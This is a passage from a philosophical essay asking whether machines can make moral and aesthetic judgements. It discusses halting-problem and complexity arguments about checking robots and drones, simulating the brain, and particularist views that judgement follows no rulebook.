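The robot could also ask for a proof of safety, which is better than trying to judge arbitrary code. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that manufacturers of real machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine. An honest engineer can make her controller easy to prove safe, for instance by ending it with an instruction that blocks any setting towards an occupied track. A robot that demanded proof would still detain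 some innocent engineers whose safe programs had no proof. It would be kinder to let them go and leave their controllers in the box, but the example doesn't allow that.

The problem also involves very little ethics. Everyone agrees that the engineer should go free if her software is safe, and the robot has no trouble with that principle. The robot fails because it cannot answer the factual question of whether the software is safe.

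### What follows for people and for weapons

Englert and colleagues' theorem is about machines equivalent to a Turing machine. They leave open whether people belong in that category, and explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard would do better than the robot. But if the guard checks the code by a step-by-step method, the original Church–Turing thesis applies to her too, and she will also fail on some programs.

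They also concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, as worst cases often are. But it is difficult to say how often an algorithm succeeds on "typical" programs, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportions depend on how one encodes them.

In their military example, set in the future, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars and caused convoys to crash. The army sends autonomous drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their autopilots. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. The linear-time proof implies that no drone can get this right for every possible autopilot.

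They conclude that it would be best never to develop autonomous weapons. For intelligent machines that people build anyway, they propose rules in addition to the proofs of correctness. Each machine would have a unique identity and a registered legal custodian, only governments could own lethal ones, and a tamper-resistant log would record what each machine did.

The theorem gives little support to a ban on weapons. It applies equally to software that inspects railway controllers or medical devices, and it gives no reason to think that a soldier with a laptop would inspect autopilots more reliably. Englert and colleagues worry more specifically that a government whose weapon had caused a war crime might call the error mathematically unavoidable. That would misuse the theorem, because although every checker must fail on some case, another checker could get that case right.

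### A drone that might never decide

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. The example is a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft at a base. From data about human conduct, the drone has inferred three commitments: to destroy military targets, aircraft first; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. It has judged that the strike fits all three and locked on to its target. Then civilians gather near the aircraft, apparently as human shields. The drone has to work out whether to abort, and if it never reaches an answer, it will carry on with the strike.

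Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine", a separate device that only checks whether the drone's deliberation will end. Passamonti argues that, because of the halting problem, no such device could establish this with certainty. The drone might therefore kill the civilians without ever having decided to. On this view, a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and within the time available. Since nobody can guarantee that the drone will, it is not a moral agent.

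The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title. It covers machines that apply general moral principles learned from examples. Passamonti leaves open whether it also covers machines programmed with such principles.

The halting problem does rule out a Moral Checking Machine that works for every possible drone. But the people launching this drone need one that works for this drone, and an engineer can make that easy by adding a timer:

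1. Deliberate for at most two seconds.
2. If that produces a verdict, act on it.
3. If it does not, abort the strike.

A drone with this program always reaches a decision. We can prove this without understanding the deliberation in the first step, because the timer stops the deliberation whatever it contains. Passamonti assumes that an undecided drone carries on with its strike, but a designer can reverse that default. Aborting can also do harm, since the aircraft might take off and bomb a town. But then the dispute is about which default is best, and the halting problem has no bearing on that.

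Passamonti thinks the conclusion holds for neural networks in particular, since nobody can read the principles they have learned. But a typical network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications on each input and then stops, and anyone can count these operations without understanding the weights. A language model that writes out its reasoning might run longer, but its operators can set a maximum length.

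Passamonti might object, with some justification, that when the timer runs out, the designer has made the decision, not the drone. But people also set defaults for themselves. A climber may decide at breakfast to turn back if she hasn't reached the summit by two o'clock, because she knows she won't be thinking clearly by then. We still regard her as a moral agent when she follows that rule. Someone could still argue that her rule is her own in a way that the drone's is not, but that is a claim about agency, and the theory of computation doesn't support it.

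Even for a drone with no timer, the argument rests on a confusion between being uncheckable and failing to decide. A program can halt on every input even if no general-purpose checker can certify that it does. Passamonti accepts that the drone may well make many decisions successfully, and that we lack only advance knowledge. To reach the conclusion, we would have to add that an agent counts as moral only if someone can guarantee beforehand that it will always decide.

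No human being meets that standard, because people freeze and run out of time. This contradicts Passamonti's claim that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", even if the decision is to continue. An operator who is still agonising when the missile lands has failed in the same way that the drone might, and nobody has a Moral Checking Machine for operators.

### Can anyone test whether a program is moral?

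In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting problem. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never orders a strike on civilians". No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof for this example resembles the argument about the engineer. Let W be a program that we know orders strikes on civilians. Given any program B and input *y*, we can write a new program that runs B on *y*, discards the result, and then does what W does. If B never halts on *y*, the new program never orders anything. If B halts, the new program orders the same strikes as W. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program orders strikes on civilians would therefore solve the halting problem.

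Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not by itself rule out a general test for moral machines, although morality looks like the kind of property the theorem covers. The theorem applies to a trait only if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Fox calls such traits semantic, and all others syntactic. "Has exactly twelve states" is a syntactic trait, and anyone can test for it by counting.

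Keeping a secret is a more important trait. Suppose one machine writes a secret in its memory, erases it and then gives a harmless answer, while another gives the same answer without ever accessing the secret. They compute the same function, but a spy who could watch their memory would learn the secret only from the first.

Fox thinks that "moral" is syntactic too, because it matters how long a machine takes. In his example, a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between hitting a cyclist, hitting a car full of elderly people, and going over a 400-metre drop. If its program takes too long, the bus goes over the drop. Another program might compute the same function in time. If being moral includes meeting a time limit, only the faster program is moral, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that it remains open whether an algorithm could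 recognise moral machines, and that the answer depends on a more exact definition of "moral".

A trait can be undecidable even when Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, as Fox also stresses. Suppose we call a machine moral if it always answers within a time proportional to the length of its input and never orders harm. The time limit makes this trait syntactic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. But the railway controllers in the linear-time proof all meet the time limit, and no algorithm can tell in general which of them ever order harm, so the trait is undecidable.

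If a machine has a fixed deadline, whether its program is moral is decidable, in the sense that a finite test could check it. A machine that must answer within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so only finitely many situations can affect what it does. Someone with a list of acceptable verdicts for all of them could test the machine on each one. This applies to the bus, which has a fixed deadline. Nobody could carry out the test, though, because the number of situations is astronomical, and people would first have to agree on the list.

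Fox also points out that Rice's theorem rules out only a test that works for every program, so people may still be able to establish what a particular program does. Engineers normally choose what to build, and can choose something they know how to check. This is less reassuring for large neural networks, because the people who train them understand so little of how they work.

### The price of the best plan

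The results so far are about problems that no algorithm solves for every input. Stenseke, whose salad bar example appeared earlier, asks what happens when an algorithm exists but takes too long. Checking every possible salad from sixty ingredients would take about 37 years at a billion salads a second. Stenseke's 2023 preprint gives "37 billion years", which is the time at one salad per second. The error does not affect the argument, because each added ingredient doubles the time, and seventy ingredients would take about 37,000 years even at the faster rate.

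Stenseke applies the same kind of analysis to three families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. For example, a consequentialist coordinating a rescue after an earthquake might be able to close the gas main, clear a road, or send a team into a school, among other things. Stenseke first makes the task unrealistically easy with an oracle that instantly returns the value of any plan. If she may take only one of *n* actions, she needs to query the oracle *n* times to find the best.

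Usually she can take several actions, and their values don't just add up. Clearing a road is worth more if an ambulance then uses it, so she has to ask about every combination. The order matters too, because it is better to close the gas main before the team goes in, so the number of plans grows even faster.

| Possible actions | Combinations | Combinations in every order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
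| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, the last figure would take about 210 years. If the values follow no pattern, there is no shortcut, because any plan she skipped might have been the best. If the values simply add up, she can consider each action separately and needs only *n* questions.

Real agents have no oracle and must predict the outcomes themselves. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less likely. Stenseke draws one for a trolley problem with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. These variables have only 256 possible combinations, but for networks of arbitrary size and shape, working out exact probabilities is NP-hard.

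NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Like nearly all computer scientists, Stenseke assumes that no such algorithm exists. Approximating the probabilities in a network is also NP-hard in general, although some networks are easy. In a chain, where each event depends only on the one before it, the work grows in proportion to the chain's length.

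Moral problems get harder to solve when the world keeps changing. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. An unwatched child may get into mischief, and what the babysitters know about that child goes out of date. Finding the best way to divide their attention is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains all of NP. Even determining whether the best policy achieves anything at all is that hard, which rules out a good approximation method for the general problem. For an agent who sees only part of the world and plans over an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable. Kindergartens can still operate because parents ask only for adequate supervision.

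### Rules and virtues

Stenseke rejects the common view that an ethics of rules and duties is simply easier to compute than one of consequences. Although a machine that has stored the right response to every situation only needs to look it up, somebody must have worked out those responses, and the machine has to recognise which situation it is in.

How much computation the Golden Rule requires depends on how it is interpreted. If it means "do only what you would accept from others", an agent checks each possible action against each of her own preferences, which is quick. But this interpretation would wrongly forbid a judge from sending anyone to prison, because she would not like to go there herself. If the agent instead checks each action against everyone else's preferences, two possible actions and eight billion people with five preferences each require 80 billion checks. A fast computer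 could do that in a couple of minutes, but it would be difficult to find out what eight billion people want.

Other rules require us to act as it would be best for everyone to act. A related idea in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. A shared signal can make the problem easier. Traffic lights, for example, signal each driver to stop or go, and each has good reason to obey as long as the others do. Computers can find some such arrangement in polynomial time, but finding the best one is NP-hard for most large games.

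Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle in the West, is about having a good character, and people acquire one through practice. Stenseke treats this as a problem of learning from examples. Suppose that a machine has to learn to recognise courage, and that it chooses from a list of *H* candidate definitions, one of which is right. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up with an error rate of at most ε, it needs no more than

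(1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ)

randomly chosen examples with correct labels. For a million candidates, an error rate of 5 per cent and a 99 per cent probability of success, that comes to about 370 examples.

That is encouragingly few. But the formula gives only the number of examples needed. The machine still has to find a definition that fits them, which is NP-hard for some kinds of definition. The formula also assumes that the right definition is on the list. Stenseke uses the example of a weather forecaster to show why some such assumption is unavoidable. The forecaster predicts sun or rain for each of three days, so there are eight possible sequences of weather. Any method will get all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three sequences, and no days right in one. Averaged over all eight sequences, no method does better than guessing.

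Learning to forecast the weather works in practice because real weather has patterns and forecasters make assumptions about them. Stenseke argues that a machine that learns morality also needs assumptions about which cases are alike, and that those assumptions need a moral justification, which the learning does not provide. He grants that the theory may have limited relevance to practice, since deep learning succeeds far more often than anyone can explain.

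### Good enough, for machines and people

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This follows if a perfect machine must always find the exact best answer in a reasonable time. But few moral theories require this of anyone, and accepting less makes a great difference.

Suppose a health service can afford clinics in 20 out of 100 villages and wants as many people as possible to live near one. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the villages, and comparing them all at a billion a second would take 17,000 years. A planner can instead put the first clinic where it reaches the most people, the next where it reaches the most people who don't yet have one nearby, and so on. This method takes fewer than 2,000 comparisons. It is proven to reach at least 63 per cent as many people as the best plan, and it often does much better.

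Stenseke mostly sets approximations aside, because someone has to decide how close is close enough. The mathematics doesn't settle the moral question of whether a plan guaranteed to reach only 63,000 people is acceptable when the best plan would reach 100,000. But this seems a strange reason to concentrate on exact solutions. The alternative to the quick plan is 17,000 years without any clinics, and any sensible theory will treat that as a harm. Many theories also require only that an act be permissible, which a second-best plan can be. For some problems, such as the kindergarten in its general form, there is no efficient approximation with a guarantee, and then we have to rely on methods that usually work.

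The arithmetic is the same for a human rescue coordinator, who can't survey 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans either. If her experience lets her see a good plan at once, the situation has a pattern that she has learned to recognise, and the worst-case results give no reason to think that a machine couldn't learn it too. She could escape these limits only if her brain did something that no computer can do efficiently, and that claim would need a separate argument about brains.

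People do seem to limit how far they reason. Stenseke cites a study of many games in which players reasoned on average only 1.5 steps ahead about what others thought others would do. Such limits can even improve behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, each has a reason to betray in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by betraying in the round before, and so on back to the first. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

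### Is it intractable to learn to be human-like?

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued more broadly, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that creating human-like cognition by training a machine on data is intractable, meaning that it would take an infeasible amount of computation. If they are right, there is no realistic hope of getting a machine to judge as people do across the full range of cases by training it on human verdicts.

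Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer in ideal conditions. She can sample as much error-free data as she likes about what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program of limited length whose behaviour in new situations is human-like somewhat more often than random behaviour would be. They prove that an efficient method for this task would imply an efficient method, using random choices, for every problem in NP. Hardly anyone believes that such methods exist, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer cannot succeed except on a small scale.

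The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof starts from a problem that is hard when the pairs of situation and response may follow any distribution. But the engineer only has to learn the distribution that humans produce, and a problem that is hard in general can be easy in a particular case. Guerzhoy added that to repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for how any particular learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

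Guerzhoy's objection seems right. If we replace the situations with photographs and the responses with names, the same reasoning would imply that learning to recognise faces is intractable, yet phones do it every day. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that recognising faces is a much narrower skill, and that nobody has shown human behaviour as a whole to be one of the easy cases. Both points are fair, but they don't establish that learning human behaviour is intractable, which the theorem was supposed to prove. How hard it is to learn people's moral and aesthetic verdicts depends on how regular those verdicts are, and the only way to find out is to collect some and try to learn them.

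## The argument that whatever a brain does can be computed

Besides training a program on human moral and aesthetic judgements, someone might simulate the brain that produces them. The brain is physical, and if a computer can simulate it closely enough, then some program can make these judgements.

1. A person's verdicts come from her brain, as it responds to signals from her senses and the rest of her body.
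2. The brain is a physical system, and everything that happens in it obeys physical laws.
3. A computer can simulate any such system as accurately as its behaviour requires.
4. So some program, given the same inputs as the person, would give verdicts that she could have given.

A finite lookup table could also give her verdicts, but only if someone had already made the judgements and entered them. With a brain simulation, the programmer would enter facts about neurons or molecules, and the simulation would produce the verdicts.

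Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses a version of this argument to predict that people will build a machine of human-level intelligence. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation would be intelligent. The brain is a machine in his sense because it consists of law-governed parts, as every other organ seems to. The emulation only has to "replicate approximate patterns of behavior".

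A dualist might reply that something non-physical affects the brain and that no computer could reproduce its effects. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence that anything non-physical interferes with neurons. Most of the other disputes are about premise 3.

### Simulating physics

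The physicist David Deutsch proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) that the Church–Turing thesis rests on a law of nature. According to Deutsch, a single universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the simulation from the original, except by luck.

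A Turing machine can only approximate the systems of classical physics. These systems can vary continuously, so they have uncountably many possible states, while a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists knew, it could simulate every real finite system.

His quantum computer computes the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine. An ordinary computer can therefore work out the quantum computer's possible outputs and their probabilities, though it may take exponentially longer.

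Deutsch stressed that his principle could turn out to be false. A physical theory might predict that some device could determine, within a fixed time, whether any program halts. Experimenters could test this theory by running programs on an ordinary computer. If a program halted after the device had indicated that it never would, the theory would be wrong. Such a device is logically possible, but nobody has found one.

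### Chaos and continuous quantities

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow rapidly. Suppose errors in a simulation of Maria's brain double every tenth of a second. An error of one part in a trillion would become as large as the quantity itself in about four seconds. Each extra decimal digit of precision would delay this by only a third of a second, so nobody could measure her brain well enough to reproduce the next hour of her life.

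But premise 3 doesn't require that. A slightly warmer room would also have changed which of her neurons fired when, and she would still have been Maria. The simulation has to behave like a possible version of her, as a good climate model produces a July that never happened but could have. If Maria would refuse to torture a child on any morning, nearly all possible Marias will refuse too. If she would stop for the stranger on six mornings out of ten, the simulation should stop in about six runs out of ten, so a single run may differ from what she actually did.

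Another worry is that the strength of a connection between two neurons is a continuous quantity, so it could in theory have infinitely many digits, and those digits could encode anything. Suppose the first binary digit is 1 if program 1 halts and 0 if it doesn't, the second digit does the same for program 2, and so on. A network that could read every digit would solve the halting problem.

*Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* accepts that such networks are logically possible but argues that the laws of nature rule them out. Noise reduces their power to that of ordinary computing machines, and nervous systems are full of noise. If noise obscures every digit after the fifth, the brain cannot use the sixth. Eliasmith similarly argues that continuity offers no special computational advantage, because a system that varies in small steps with some noise can have the useful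 properties of chaos. A simulation can therefore round its numbers and add random noise of about the right size.

### Non-computable physics

Penrose concluded from his argument about Gödel's theorems that some physical process in the brain is non-computable. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't supply such a process, so he looked to a future theory that would unite it with gravity. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, until it settles into one of them. Penrose proposed that gravity makes it settle, in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

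In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and estimated that the superpositions could last up to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Even a long-lasting superposition would support Penrose's argument only if the missing theory were non-computable, and there is no experimental evidence for that.

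If Penrose is right, premise 3 is false. But an artificial system might still be able to judge as people do, because, as Chalmers points out, engineers might build devices that use the same quantum processes.

In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published a result that seems to show non-computability in established physics. They studied the wave equation, which describes sound, among other things, and found a starting wave whose height a program can calculate everywhere, to any accuracy. But at a certain later time, the wave's height at a certain point is a number that no program can calculate to every accuracy requested.

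In their example, a spherical wave converges on its centre, where its height depends on how steep the wave was at the start. If a curve has ever finer wrinkles, a program may be able to calculate its height everywhere even though no program can calculate its slope at some point.

In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that a computer can calculate the later wave if it also receives the slopes of the starting wave. Real air and brain tissue also have no wrinkles finer than their molecules. Even in the original example, a program can give the height to twenty decimal places by printing those twenty digits. No single program can give as many digits as anyone asks for, but a noisy brain doesn't depend on the twentieth.

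### Undecidable questions about simple systems

A system may be easy to simulate even if some questions about it are undecidable. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of an infinite grid is either alive or dead. A living square survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. A child can work out each step on squared paper. Yet no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, because some patterns act as computers and such an algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem.

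To learn what a pattern looks like after 1,000 steps, one can carry out the 1,000 steps. The undecidable question is about an unlimited future. Similarly, there may be no algorithm that can tell, for every possible person with an endless life, whether she would ever betray her brother. But to find out what Maria decides this morning, a simulation only has to cover the morning.

### Do organisms do something that algorithms can't?

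Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that living things differ from algorithms in how they handle relevance. Maria's morning has countless features, including the colour of the stranger's car, the weather, the time, and her brother's bad back. Before she can weigh anything, she has to pick out what matters. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could do this in general:

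1. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant to an organism, and relevant things have no property in common.
2. An algorithm works only within a frame that somebody has already defined, such as a set of possible inputs and a goal.
3. If a second algorithm chooses the frame, it needs a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so they don't do it by an algorithm.

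Jaeger and colleagues trace this ability to how organisms build and maintain themselves. A cell's enzymes, for instance, drive the reactions that replace its enzymes. An organism therefore has a goal of its own, to stay alive, and things are good or bad for it. Even a bacterium swims towards food and away from poison. They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithmic model can completely capture a system whose parts produce one another in this circular way. They conclude that if Rosen was right, the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis is false.

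They also hold that their account is fully compatible with the known laws of physics, and that an algorithm can approximate what organisms do. These concessions make it hard to see where a simulation would go wrong. Suppose a programmer simulates a bacterium molecule by molecule. She needs a list of molecules and the laws that govern them, but no list of what is relevant to bacteria. If the laws are right and the approximation is good enough, the simulated bacterium will swim up a simulated sugar gradient for the same chemical reasons as a real one. The program doesn't have to choose what is relevant by explicit reasoning, so it avoids the regress in step 3.

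The circular production of enzymes does not prevent simulation either, because the programmer can start with all the enzymes in place, as every real cell does, and then calculate how they change from moment to moment.

Jaeger and colleagues could answer that this bacterium only mimics life, since nothing is really at stake for it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes a similar view, comparing a simulation to a map that people mistake for the territory. But that objection is about whether the program judges as a person does, and it gives no reason to expect the program's verdicts to differ from a person's.

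### Do we need a perfect model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, argue that a computer can emulate the mind only in part, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. They answer the simulation argument in detail in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They claim that we can never obtain a brain's equations and starting state, because a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They are materialists, and they don't claim that a brain would be uncomputable if we knew both.

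Landgrebe and Smith also argue that minds are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that averages over many cases may not match what happens in one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a game in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If each player starts with £100, after 100 rounds the average is about £13,000 and the typical player has 52p. Machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and Landgrebe and Smith think this is never true of human life.

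However, a program of a few lines can simulate Peters's game, so a system can be non-ergodic and still be simulated. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are far less regular than the game. They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain couldn't forecast an open-ended environment. But Maria can't forecast it either. She has to respond to the broken-down car when she sees it, and so would a simulation of her.

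Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two claims in their earlier book: that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, and that nobody ever could. He finds support only for the first, since they offer no impossibility proof like the one for the halting problem. He also denies that a perfect model is necessary, because human beings differ and a machine only has to come within the human range. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* finds a related ambiguity in the idea of emulating a brain with enough fidelity, which might refer to a type of brain or to one particular brain.

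Rapaport's second point seems decisive against the demand for data on 10²⁶ particles. If voltages and connections between neurons determine what a person decides, most of the particles don't need separate treatment. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines won't be able to handle sequences of words or symbols that weren't in their training material. That is hard to reconcile with the AI proofs of 2026, which solved problems nobody had solved before.

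### Brain simulation by 2026

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the data for simulating a human brain don't yet exist. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. The table gives their figures, except for the neuron counts, which are standard estimates.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | Recordings of single neurons |
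|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about ten whole nervous systems | about half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | scans of whole brains, still being traced | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brains, female and male | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³, with about 120,000 neurons | about a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | very small regions, in patients |

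Researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. Many of the recordings are also too slow to capture individual signals, and nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping every neuron in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring.

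Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and use "simulation" for one that matches only the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

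The most advanced brain models are of flies. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes one that the company Eon Systems presented in March 2026, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The network controls a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But the network's connections never change with experience, so it can't form memories. A copy of Maria with the same defect could make her brother a promise today and not remember it tomorrow.

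In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, described in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Programmers soon had models based on it playing the video game Doom, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Playing Doom is poor evidence that the models copy the fly's brain faithfully, because real flies don't play the game and somebody had to decide which neurons would control it.

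Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond may all matter, and most models leave them out. Premise 3 could be true even if "as accurately as its behaviour requires" meant far more accurately than anyone can currently measure.

### A program that nobody can write yet

If the premises are true, some program would judge Maria's case as she might, but the argument gives no way to find that program. Mathematics has many such results. For example, John Nash proved that the first player can always win the board game Hex, but his proof doesn't include a winning strategy.

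The program's verdicts would also be no better than Maria's. If she judges people harshly when she is hungry, a faithful simulation will do the same when its simulated blood sugar falls. The argument leaves open whether the simulation would feel anything. Chalmers believes a close enough copy would have a mind, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

The program would contain trillions of connection strengths and instructions for updating them. Like a face-recognition program, it would contain no explicit rules for its judgements, such as when to break a promise or what makes a painting balanced.

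## Philosophical arguments that judgement follows no rulebook

Many philosophers think nobody could write adequate rules for judgement, and they make much the same argument about both ethics and art. Someone proposes a list of rules, and a competent judge describes a case where applying them mechanically gives the wrong verdict. The proposer can add an exception, but then the judge thinks of another case. If this always happens, judgement can't be codified. Some opponents of autonomous weapons have drawn the much stronger conclusion that no machine can exercise moral judgement.

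### Why no rule makes a vase delicate

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant denied that any rule could oblige a person to find something beautiful. He imagined someone reading him a poem that he didn't enjoy. Even if that person quoted famous critics and showed that the poem obeyed all their rules, Kant would stop his ears rather than let a proof decide his judgement. To judge the poem beautiful, he would have to take pleasure in it himself.

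For Kant, someone who calls a wine pleasant means only that she likes it, but someone who calls a building beautiful expects everyone else to agree, even though she can't prove that they should. Kant thought this expectation was reasonable because the pleasure comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, faculties that all human beings have. His denial that taste follows rules is about how a person may reach a verdict, so a program that predicted which poems he would enjoy wouldn't contradict him. He could reply that the program was forecasting his taste without having any itself.

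The British philosopher Frank Sibley made the case against rules more precisely in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959). A flat figure with four equal straight sides and four right angles is square, and recognising this takes no taste. The conditions for calling someone "intelligent" are looser. Playing chess well and grasping arguments quickly aren't essential, but they always count in favour, and enough such signs establish that a person is intelligent. Sibley argued that words like "graceful", "delicate" and "balanced" don't have even these looser conditions. Delicate things often have pale colours, thin lines and gentle curves, but a vase with all of these may be insipid instead. Regular metre and rhyme can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

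Sibley thought that a thing's grace depends on its non-aesthetic features, so that moving a single line may destroy it, but that no description of those features, however full, guarantees that the thing is graceful. He allowed that a description can sometimes rule out an aesthetic quality, since a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

Sibley also considered a man who lacks taste and wants to hide it. By watching which things sensitive people call delicate, the man might work out some generalisations and often say the right thing. But he could never be confident, because a slight change in the object might make his generalisations wrong. A program that learns from people's ratings works in much the same way. Sibley, however, was considering what one person could notice and remember, and had no evidence about what a machine might do with a million examples.

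### Morals that hold for the most part

Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judgement in particular cases depends on perception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). He compared good judgement to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. A law has to be general, so a judge must sometimes correct it by working out what the lawmaker would have wanted in an unforeseen case.

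McDowell (1979) gave the best-known modern version of this argument in *Virtue and Reason*. He argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". On his view, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires of her, and doesn't deduce it from a principle of kindness. He compared this sensitivity to perception.

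Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, draws on McDowell and on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that we should expect rules to fail because they can cover only features that could occur again, while some of what matters between friends or relatives is unique to them. Suppose Maria's brother once gave up a job abroad to look after her when she was ill. A rule about gratitude would leave out much of their shared history, which may affect how bad it would be for her to let him down today.

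The uniqueness of each case is a good reason to distrust short rules, but a weaker reason to think that no algorithm could judge them. Phones can recognise someone's sister even though every photograph of her is unique. A program without information about Maria's illness would be at a disadvantage, but so would a human adviser in the same position.

Jonathan Dancy, the most radical of these philosophers, calls his view particularism and bases it on the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he begins with an example about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that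 it is blue, not an outweighed reason to believe that it is red.

Dancy argues that moral reasons behave in the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's forehead is normally considerate, but that consideration does not make the act any better if the person is torturing someone. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* repeats his example that telling the truth is generally good, but willingly telling a Gestapo agent even the time of day is not. Dancy therefore denies that a lie always counts against an act. The British philosopher W. D. Ross accepted in 1930 that a more important duty can outweigh the duty to tell the truth, but he held that a lie always counts against an act to some extent.

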